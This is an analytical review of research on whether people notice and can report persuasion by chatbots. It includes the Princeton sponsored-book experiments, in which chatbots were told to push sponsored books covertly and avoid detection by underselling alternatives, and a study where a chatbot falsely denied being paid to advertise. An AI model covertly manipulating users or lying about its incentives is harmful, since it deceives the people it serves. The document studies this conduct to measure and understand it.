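Suppose 200 people talk with a chatbot. Half of them realise that the researchers want them to change their minds, and oblige by moving their ratings 10 points. The other half notice nothing and don't move. Nobody in this example has been influenced without noticing. But suppose the probe misclassifies 20 people from each half. The "unaware" group now contains 80 people who noticed nothing and 20 who noticed, so its average shift is

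(80 × 0 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 2 points

A researcher could report a two-point effect of unnoticed influence that is entirely due to errors in the probe. If half of those who noticed the influence concealed that they had, and there were no other errors, the false effect would be 500 / 150, or about 3.3 points.

This is a case of regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on one measure tend to be less extreme on another, unless the two correlate perfectly. If z is a person's distance from the group average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between awareness and the effect being studied, then

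expected z for the effect = r × z for awareness

Shanks simulated 200 people with a correlation of 0.28 between awareness and the effect. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, but the formula predicts that they will be only 0.36 below average on the effect. The group as a whole showed a large effect, averaging 101 on the simulated scale, so people with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64, even though the simulation contained no unconscious influence. If the probe were as uninformative as a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be expected to show the full average effect.

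Retesting can reveal awareness that a first test missed. In a visual search experiment that Shanks reanalysed, 14 of 40 participants scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test. If they had been unaware, they should have done no better on the second half. Nine improved, two got worse, and the average for the 14 rose above chance.

Researchers dispute how much this damages published findings. *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021), by Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin, argues that Shanks overestimates the artefact. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* replies to them. The dispute is mostly about the artefact's size and how to correct for it, so a study that sorts its participants this way should at least estimate it.

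The error can also bias studies of manipulation in the other direction. Suppose people who notice the chatbot's aim resist it completely, while those who don't notice move 10 points. With the same 20 misclassifications in each half, the "unaware" group moves 8 points on average and the "aware" group moves 2. The study would underestimate how much noticing protects people.

Shanks recommends using two independent measures of awareness, one to select the unaware participants and the other to check that they are unaware. The two measures can be the odd and even questions of a single test. This deals with random errors but not with concealment, because someone who hides what they know on the first measure will probably hide it on the second. To estimate concealment, researchers could have a confederate tell a random subset of participants about the chatbot's instructions and count how many admit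 to knowing.

According to Shanks, it is better still not to sort people afterwards. A comparison between randomly assigned groups, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, doesn't depend on whether people are willing to admit what they noticed.

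## How often people notice covert persuasion

Even if everyone answered honestly, it would be hard to say how often people notice covert persuasion, because some people report influence that wasn't there, and "noticing" can mean anything from finding a remark odd to working out who paid for it.

### From a cue to a response

Research on what noticing persuasion involves often starts from the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people learn over their lives how persuaders operate, and use this knowledge when someone tries to persuade them.

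A chatbot that helps people choose a novel might have instructions to promote one title. To notice this, the customer first needs a cue, such as a warm paragraph about one book and a flat sentence about each of the others. The customer must then infer a motive, for instance that the shop earns more from that book, and this is easier for someone who knows that chatbots can carry advertising. After that inference, a remark that had seemed like advice, such as "you'll love this, since you enjoy sea stories", looks like a sales technique. Finally, the customer responds, perhaps by discounting the praise, asking about other books, or taking the book anyway because it still sounds good. Friestad and Wright did not assume that people who recognise persuasion will always resist it.

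People can stop at any of these steps, so the wording of a question affects how many seem to have noticed. They need only notice the cue to say that the chatbot praised one book more than the others, but to say it was biased they also need some idea of a motive.

How often people notice persuasion also depends on the kind of conversation. Most participants in the British policy experiment seem to have realised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it argued openly for one side, which was hard to miss. Persuasion is harder to notice in shopping advice, because an honest assistant also recommends products.

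### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory offers a way to handle mistaken reports. A hit is a report of influence from someone whom the chatbot did try to influence, and a false alarm is the same report from someone whose chatbot did nothing of the kind. Two numbers then describe a group's answers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well people tell the two situations apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

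Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the difference at all. Response bias, written c, is how reluctant people are to say yes, whatever they saw:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people talk with a manipulative chatbot and 22 report manipulation, while another 100 talk with an honest one and 10 report it. Sensitivity (d′) is then −0.77 − (−1.28), or about 0.5, and response bias (c) is about 1.0. These people can barely tell the chatbots apart and are reluctant to report manipulation.

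If a newspaper scandal about chatbots made everyone more suspicious, the hit rate might rise to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. The hit rate would have nearly tripled, but d′ would still be about 0.5. A researcher who had recruited only people with the manipulative chatbot would report that people had become much better at detecting manipulation, when they had only become more likely to say yes.

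The formula assumes that people's impressions of manipulation follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups. One yes-or-no answer per person can't test this, though confidence ratings could.

The invented numbers also show that one person's answer is weak evidence. If half of all chatbots were manipulative, 69% of the people who said yes would be right (22 out of 32). Among those who said no, 46% would still have met a manipulative chatbot (78 out of 168), so a "no" should barely change our estimate. If only one chatbot in ten were manipulative, about 80% of the people who said yes would have met an honest one.

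### Adverts and interfaces

Researchers faced an earlier version of this problem with native advertising, which imitates the content around it. The recognition task in the Persuasion Knowledge Scales includes examples without a brand, so d′ can be calculated properly. The false-alarm rate on those examples was 8%, and the hit rates were 62% for the subtle placement and 82% for the prominent one, which give d′ values of about 1.7 and 2.3. Both are far better than in the invented example. But the task asked people directly whether an example contained advertising, and someone reading a blog for pleasure, without that prompt, would probably do worse.

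Dark patterns are deceptive interface designs, such as hidden opt-outs and confusing menus, that push people towards choices they would not otherwise make. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on them, including an audit that found thousands of instances across roughly 11,000 shopping websites. Another audit found at least one in 95% of popular mobile apps. In an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but people often didn't notice the subtle ones, so the dark patterns they report are probably a biased sample of those that work.

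### The Princeton shopping experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on chatbots. It reports two preregistered experiments conducted in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The system secretly selected a random fifth of the books it displayed to be sponsored, so sponsored books should have suited people no better than the rest. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

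There were five conditions:

- In *search placement*, participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.
- In *chat placement*, a chatbot displayed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- In *chat persuasion*, the chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books without revealing this.
- In *labelled persuasion*, it pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books.
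- In *concealed persuasion*, it also had instructions to keep participants from detecting what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Within each condition, the rate of sponsored choices did not differ significantly between models.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought were favoured from a list of everything they had seen. "Detection accuracy" is the share of a person's picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

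| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Correct picks among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

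Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled those choices compared with search placement, yet fewer than a quarter of participants reported any bias. Those who did report it mostly knew which books the chatbot had favoured.

Detection accuracy for chat persuasion was 17.9%, below the 20% that participants would average if they noticed nothing, said yes anyway and picked a book at random. The score is that low because everyone who said no got zero, including anyone who had a vague suspicion but didn't report it. It therefore mixes sensitivity with response bias. Asking everyone to guess which books the chatbot was promoting could separate the two. If those who said no still guessed right more than 20% of the time, they had picked up more than their first answer showed.

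There is also no clean false-alarm rate, because every condition promoted something. The 11.7% who reported bias on the search page could have been right, since sponsored books did sit at the top. Most of them probably hadn't spotted this, as their picks were correct about as often as chance would predict. But they may have noticed that the catalogue favoured popular titles, since it came from Goodreads lists of the decade's best books, and the phrase "any bias" is broad enough to include that.

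If we use chat placement as a substitute for an honest chatbot, d′ is about 0.5 for chat persuasion and 0.2 for concealed persuasion. These values estimate how well people distinguished a chatbot that tried to persuade them from one that only listed sponsored books first. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for labelled persuasion, but I would not trust it. The warning may have made people more willing to say yes as well as better informed, and we can't separate these effects using a false-alarm rate from people who received no warning. That would require another group who received the warning and then talked with a chatbot that promoted nothing.

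In the labelled condition, 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias, even though they had learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and the labels told them which. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, which in Friestad and Wright's terms means that the message never changed its meaning. Or people may not call it bias when a shop openly promotes its products. Under either explanation, a "no" to this question does not mean that a person was unaware of the promotion, and that probably applies to some of the "no" answers in the other conditions too.

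### How much influence went unreported

Salvi and colleagues compare the 61.2% of people who chose sponsored books with the share who detected the influence, and describe the difference as a wide zone of undetected manipulation. The difference exaggerates how much manipulation went undetected, because some of the 61.2% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

A more cautious calculation uses chat placement as the baseline. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over that condition, so it must have changed the choice of at least 34 in every 100 people. Only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if the chatbot swayed all 22, about 12 more in every 100 chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion and did not report bias. Sampling error could move that estimate by several points in either direction. The true figure is probably higher, since some people who noticed the bias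 likely resisted it.

For concealed persuasion, the same calculation doesn't show that anyone was influenced without reporting bias. The chatbot changed the choice of at least 14 people in every 100, and about 15 in every 100 reported bias. It would be strange if these were the same people, but group averages can't rule it out. The researchers also ran the labelled and concealed conditions two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two rounds depend on the samples being similar.

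Telling the chatbots to conceal their persuasion also lowered the persuasion rate, from 61.2% to 40.7%. They used some effective tactics less. On average, they wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, down from 67 without the instruction, and they tailored their praise to the reader's tastes less often. This tradeoff between avoiding notice and persuading might not hold for other models or instructions.

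The chatbots' techniques may explain why so few people noticed the persuasion. Lavish praise for sponsored books was nearly universal, but the best predictor of a sponsored choice was whether the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily. Customers can notice when a book is oversold, but to notice that four others are being undersold, they would need to know what a fair description of those books looks like. The chatbots chose their own techniques in each conversation, so we can't be sure that these techniques caused the choices.

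Overall satisfaction ratings did not show whether the chatbot had tried to persuade people. People rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 both when the chatbot pushed sponsored books and when it only listed them first. They rated the search page 3.85.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested how much participants valued the book they had picked. Each person could keep it or exchange it for $1. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

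| Condition | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences between conditions before debriefing were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with a chatbot should have been more likely to take the money. Participants' confidence that the book suited them also did not differ significantly between conditions, which gives this conclusion some support. But about two-thirds of participants gave up a book for a dollar, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. Most people seem not to have cared much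 which book they had, so the offer is a weak test of whether the chatbots had talked them into a book they didn't want.

After the debriefing, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition. In the chat persuasion condition, 26 people switched from the book to the cash, about one in six of those who had first kept the book, and 5 switched the other way.

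The fall for search placement was only 1.2 points and was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that trust in a conversation is unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Only people who had picked a sponsored book learned anything uncomfortable about their own choice, and chat persuasion had nearly three times as many of them as search placement. The fall was 3.2 points for chat placement, where sponsored choices were almost as rare as in search placement. This fits the researchers' account better, but the two-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be chance.

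People in the labelled condition gave up their books at the same rate as other participants, although they had known about the sponsorship all along. Salvi and colleagues think they learned more from the debriefing, which described the study as research on AI manipulation, than from the labels.

### Seeing the brand and missing the advert

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, helps to locate the step at which people fail to notice. It tested a chatbot that worked adverts into its answers. The figures here come from the preprint, which later appeared in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025). The researchers told 179 people that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Some used a chatbot without adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. The chatbot mentioned the advertised products about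 eight times per conversation.

The researchers used two models, and in the four groups with adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands. Fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. All the information was on the screen, but this participant did not infer the motive behind it.

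Some people mistook the advertising links for references, so the links made the message look better sourced even though they had changed its meaning. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts.

About half of the people whose chats were labeled said they hadn't noticed the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked on it. The chat logs contain better evidence of noticing, because participants raised the subject there without being prompted by a researcher. About 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it kept mentioning. Another participant complained that the chatbot had at first falsely denied being paid to advertise.

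Unlike the Princeton experiments, the study by Tang and colleagues included a group whose chatbot promoted nothing. Towards the end, all participants rated whether the chatbot had been advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. Answers from the group without adverts could provide a false-alarm rate, but the main text of the preprint doesn't report one. That rate would be useful because an ordinary chatbot also names brands when someone asks for a meal plan or a holiday itinerary. The study may also overestimate how often people would notice such adverts elsewhere. Its chatbot inserted the product whenever it was even remotely relevant, and nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, which had no such adverts at the time, so they could compare the two.

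### When agreeable behaviour passes as normal

Shi and colleagues studied tactics that are less visible than a brand name. They gave 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with one neutral chatbot response and one containing a manipulative tactic. Participants said which response they preferred, whether they perceived anything manipulative, and how they would react.

Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed authority it didn't have, turned to sexual role-play, pried into private matters or seemed to have something to sell. They also noticed overconfidence and unsupported agreement. But they often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment. A few recognised a tactic and preferred that response anyway, because it was comforting,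 convenient or entertaining.

The study used 34 people and invented scenarios, so it can't establish how often ordinary users notice manipulation. But its participants had an easier task than most users, because they had no stake in the conversations they read and saw a neutral response beside each manipulative one. They still missed flattery, which suggests that many people would miss it when they are the ones being flattered.

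Honest chatbots are polite and wordy too, so a person who treated politeness as a warning sign would constantly raise false alarms. Muir and colleagues' participants knew that friendliness can hide a speaker's intentions, but friendliness is just as common among people and machines with nothing to hide. It would therefore be unfair to call people careless for missing covert persuasion.

Pairs of responses like these would also make a good test of sensitivity. If participants had to say which of the two was manipulative, a general reluctance to accuse would no longer affect the result. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 would choose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But users outside the laboratory see only one response and have to imagine the neutral version.

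## Whether people can tell what changed their minds

People who notice that a chatbot's reply is manipulative may still not know whether it influenced them. Researchers often ask them questions such as "did the conversation influence your opinion?" To answer accurately, people have to estimate a causal effect, not just remember what happened.

### The missing comparison

Statisticians define the effect of a message on person i as the difference between two opinions:

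effect = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Y_i(1) is person i's opinion after receiving the message, and Y_i(0) is the opinion they would have held at that moment without it. Someone who has talked with a chatbot knows their Y_i(1), but neither they nor a researcher can observe their Y_i(0). Researchers can use a control group to estimate the average Y_i(0) among similar people. This lets them estimate the message's average effect, but not show that a particular participant is wrong about how it affected them.

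To judge whether a chatbot influenced them, people presumably compare their opinion now with the one they held beforehand, which can mislead them in either direction. Suppose a voter is drifting away from a party and a chatbot talks them out of leaving. Their opinion is the same before and after, so they may report no influence, although the chatbot had a large effect. Suppose another voter would have come round to a policy just by thinking about it for ten minutes, but talks to the chatbot instead. They will credit the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway.

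They also have to remember the earlier opinion correctly. If B_i is what the person thought before and M_i is what they remember having thought, then the change they remember has three parts:

Y_i(1) − M_i = [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)] + [Y_i(0) − B_i] + [B_i − M_i]

The first bracket is the effect of the message, the second is the change that would have happened anyway, and the third is the error in memory. If people remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, the third cancels some of the first, and they will honestly report less influence than there was.

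### Misremembered opinions

Memory does seem to go wrong in this way. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), an influential review of what people can report about their own thinking, describes two early experiments. In the first, Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own views. Students who believe they freely chose to write such an essay typically move towards the position they defend, and these students did. Bem and McConnell then asked them to recall the opinion they had stated a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the students who had changed their minds gave their new opinion as their old one.

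Goethals and Reckman (1973) produced much larger shifts in opinion. They surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a confederate who argued persistently for the other side. Opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most supporters ended up against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check them.

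Students in the control group remembered their original positions well. The students who had originally supported busing now remembered having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position, although most said that it had broadened their awareness or supported what they already thought. Embarrassment could explain some of this, but the warning gave students a good reason not to misreport their earlier views to seem consistent.

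Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested beliefs about the factual claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Students rated the claim from 1 to 9 early in the semester, and the researchers invited back only those with fairly strong views. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, these students read a one-sided text about the research that either agreed or disagreed with their view. They then rated the claim again and tried to recall their first rating. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117.

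On the table's scale, 1 is the strongest form of each student's original view and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite view.

| Group | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

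Students who read an opposing text changed their views by about 1.8 points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the second. By their own recollection, they had changed by 0.44 points in each experiment, about a quarter of the measured change.

Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers selected students with strong ratings, and even students who read the text they agreed with expressed slightly milder views afterward. But the researchers assigned the texts at random, and students had given their first ratings weeks before reading them. If memory were unbiased, the two groups should have recalled similar ratings. Their recalled ratings differed by 1.10 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second, so the text must have altered what students remembered believing.

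Paying closer attention doesn't seem to help much. Students who were better at recognising sentences from the text, or who could list more of its evidence, were no more accurate in recalling their earlier beliefs. These null results come from modest samples, but they don't support the idea that careful readers can tell when a text has changed their minds.

Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations, which could both be true. The new belief may come to mind most easily, especially if the old one was vague. People may also infer their past opinion from their present one and an assumption about how much such opinions change. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed the second explanation in 1989 and suggested that Goethals and Reckman's students had assumed their attitudes were stable.

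People can also make the opposite mistake and report a change that didn't happen, if they assume that their views changed. In some studies, participants who had read evidence on both sides of a controversy said that their original views had grown stronger, but Wolfe and Williams note that ratings taken before and after reading tend not to show this. Answers to "did you change your mind?" can therefore overstate persuasion as well as understate it, so researchers who want to measure change should record opinions beforehand.

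### Plausible reasons

Even someone who remembers their old opinion perfectly still has to work out what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people do this mostly by judging what would plausibly have caused such a change. They think we have little or no direct access to the process itself, so an answer that feels like introspection is closer to a guess about what changes people's minds in general.

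In their best-known example, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, but in fact they found the features irritating because they disliked him.

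People also blamed things that had not influenced them. Most students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had no detectable effect. Complaints about manipulation may be mistaken in the same way. People who expect sad music to be persuasive may report that the music in a charity appeal swayed them, even if the appeal would have worked just as well without it.

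Any single report is hard to prove wrong. In one experiment, students memorised word pairs and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%, yet students almost never named the word pair as their reason. They said, for instance, that their mother used Tide. About half of the students who gave the target answer after a cue could have been right about their reason, since half as many gave it without one.

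Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals for each word, dividing the number of students who reported an influence when asked directly by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words no students reported the influence, and for others far more reported it than the cue was estimated to have influenced.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people know more than an outsider does about what influences them. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged her on four qualities, then said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from brief descriptions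 of the details.

| Judgment | Correlation between participants' reports and the true effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, probably because everyone knows that good academic credentials make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard would be useful for chatbot studies. If strangers could predict how much influence participants will report from a one-line description of the conversation, we would learn little from those reports about what happened in it.

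On this account, people should be fairly good at reporting the effect of an obvious influence that they regard as persuasive, such as a striking statistic. They should be bad at reporting the effect of the order in which a chatbot lists options, or of what it leaves out.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would sound silly. Participants may also often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers had varied.

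### Defending opinions one never held

Choice blindness experiments test people's explanations more directly, because the researcher knows that participants are explaining an opinion they did not give. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) adapted the method from images to moral attitudes.

Researchers asked 160 people to fill in a survey of moral principles or current issues on a clipboard. As participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper replaced two of the statements with their opposites, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that this should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to read some statements aloud and explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite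 of the position they had marked minutes earlier.

Participants who accepted a reversed answer may not have been persuaded by it. They may have assumed that they misread the statement, or been too polite to dispute an answer in their own handwriting. Later work makes politeness a less satisfying explanation. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to political questions and then measured their attitudes again. Attitudes moved towards the false answers, and some of the change remained a week later. The change was larger when people had given arguments for the altered position.

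Participants in these experiments received false information about what they already thought, then supplied arguments themselves without being offered any. So when someone gives good reasons for a new opinion, we can't infer that those reasons produced it. The reasons may entitle the person to keep the opinion, but they don't rule out manipulation.

### What the replies to Nisbett and Wilson establish

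Many psychologists and philosophers think Nisbett and Wilson went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 with *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. According to its summary on PhilArchive, they objected that the theory was stated in an unfalsifiable way, that it defined causality incorrectly, and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. They also reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows study and found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

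The correlations in that study are less decisive than they look. Each one compares averages for only five details, and with five points a correlation near zero is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Averaging also removes information about how a persuadee differs from other people, which is what the persuadee is most likely to know and an observer is most likely to miss. If the spilled coffee put off one participant and charmed another, both could report this correctly, but the average would show no effect.

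This criticism undermines the claim that people who were persuaded know no more than strangers about what affected them. But they still can't observe Y_i(0), and their memory of their earlier opinions is still unreliable.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) set out conditions under which people's reports should be accurate. People can usually say what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, or if someone asks them immediately afterwards. Their reports become unreliable when a researcher asks why they did something, or about information they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats the dispute between the two pairs of researchers as typical of polarised positions on introspection. The two pairs disagree less about persuasion than this suggests,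 since "did it influence you?" is close to the kind of question Ericsson and Simon would expect people to answer badly.

Their conditions suggest a better method, which is to have people think aloud while they talk with a chatbot. A person might say "I hadn't considered the cost" or "it keeps coming back to this supplier". Such remarks show which considerations the person noticed and when, and a researcher could compare them with the chatbot's goal. They would still miss anything the person didn't notice, which probably includes the chatbot's most effective omissions.

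The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett, 2023). Participants chose repeatedly between options with several attributes, as one might choose between flats by rent, size and location. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and found that people's own accounts matched the estimates fairly accurately.

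This is good evidence against the view that people are generally ignorant of how they decide. But a manipulator can leave people's weights alone and change the information they apply them to. The Princeton shoppers might have known that they cared more about plot than length without realizing that the chatbot had described the plots of four books perfunctorily and the fifth with enthusiasm. A manipulator can also change the weights, for instance by making a minor risk seem urgent. Someone could then describe their current weights correctly without knowing that they had changed.

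A philosophical reply has a similar limit. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, introspection is supposed to reveal the process, so a shopper who fails to identify a cause has not failed at introspection. This may well be right, and it resembles Newell and Shanks' warning against asking people about remote causes. But if introspection isn't meant to reveal causes, it can't tell people whether a chatbot changed their mind, because that is a question about a cause.

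### Writing assistants and moral advice

Studies of AI influence let us compare the effect people report with the effect researchers measure. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many of the people who had the assistant did not recognise that it was slanted.

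Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about contested questions, such as the death penalty, while an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions supported, but most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Attitudes moved more than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the effect.

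Writing may be an especially difficult case for self-report. A person who accepts a suggested half-sentence and finishes it has produced something that looks like their own opinion, and may later treat it as evidence of what they think. The experiments don't establish this mechanism, but it would fit the choice blindness study, in which people who gave arguments shifted their views more.

The researchers also told people about the bias, either in a warning before they wrote or in a debriefing afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, by contrast, a card describing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. This may be because the card named the position the chatbot would argue for, and participants could argue back. People who learn that an assistant is biased still have to work out how far it has changed their views before they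 can correct for it, and they don't know what they would otherwise have thought.

In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), 767 American participants read a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, along with advice written by ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. Their judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

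That figure alone doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken. If the advice changed one judgment in five, all of the 80% could be right. But random assignment allows a stricter test. The researchers can ask everyone which judgment they would have made without the advice, and compare the answers of people who read arguments for the sacrifice with those of people who read arguments against it. Because chance decided who read what, the two groups should give similar answers. If people in the first group are more likely to say they would have approved of the sacrifice anyway, some of them must be mistaking the chatbot's conclusion for their own. The size of the difference would show how much influence the participants as a group had failed to recognise, but not which participants had missed it.

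## Why people think others are easier to influence

People who can't tell whether a message changed their own minds may still have firm opinions about what it does to other people. If those opinions are more accurate than their judgments about themselves, researchers could learn more by asking "would this manipulate other people?" That question is also easier to answer honestly, because saying yes doesn't mean admitting that one was fooled.

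### The third-person effect

In 1983 W. Phillips Davison described the "third-person effect", people's tendency to believe that media messages influence others more than themselves. To measure it, researchers usually show people a message and ask them to rate its influence on themselves and on another group, such as classmates or the general public. The effect is the gap between the two ratings. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, list studies that found it for news, advertising, pornography and offensive music, among other things. The effect also predicts support for censorship.

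The gap is fairly large. A meta-analysis of 32 published and unpublished studies found an average correlation of r = 0.50 between whom people were rating (themselves or others) and how much influence they reported. The gap was larger among college students and in nonrandom samples, so the average may overstate it for the general public.

The size of the gap also depends on the message and on who the "others" are. People sometimes report more influence on themselves than on others when they think being influenced is good, as some did with well-made AIDS campaigns. Duck, Hogg and Terry (1998), in *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility*, found that the gap for television adverts grew when 121 participants compared themselves with people who differed from them individually. Whether those people belonged to the same group as the participants made no difference, which the researchers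 had not expected. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Social Media Metrics and Personal Relevance of Health Information*, showed 87 adults health posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo. The gap varied with how many likes, comments and reposts a post had, and with how relevant it was to the reader.

### Which estimate is wrong

Suppose every student in a class says that an article moved their own opinion by one point and the average classmate's by three. They can't all be right, because they are one another's classmates. But the gap alone doesn't show whether they underestimated the effect on themselves, overestimated it for others, or both. If they had compared themselves with the general public, they might all have been right, since the public could be easier to persuade.

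Earlier studies tried to settle this by comparing both ratings with measured attitude change, and reached opposite conclusions. Douglas and Sutton point out that these studies measured attitudes on one scale and perceived change on another. A person who rates an article's influence as "+2" may not have moved two points on the attitude scale.

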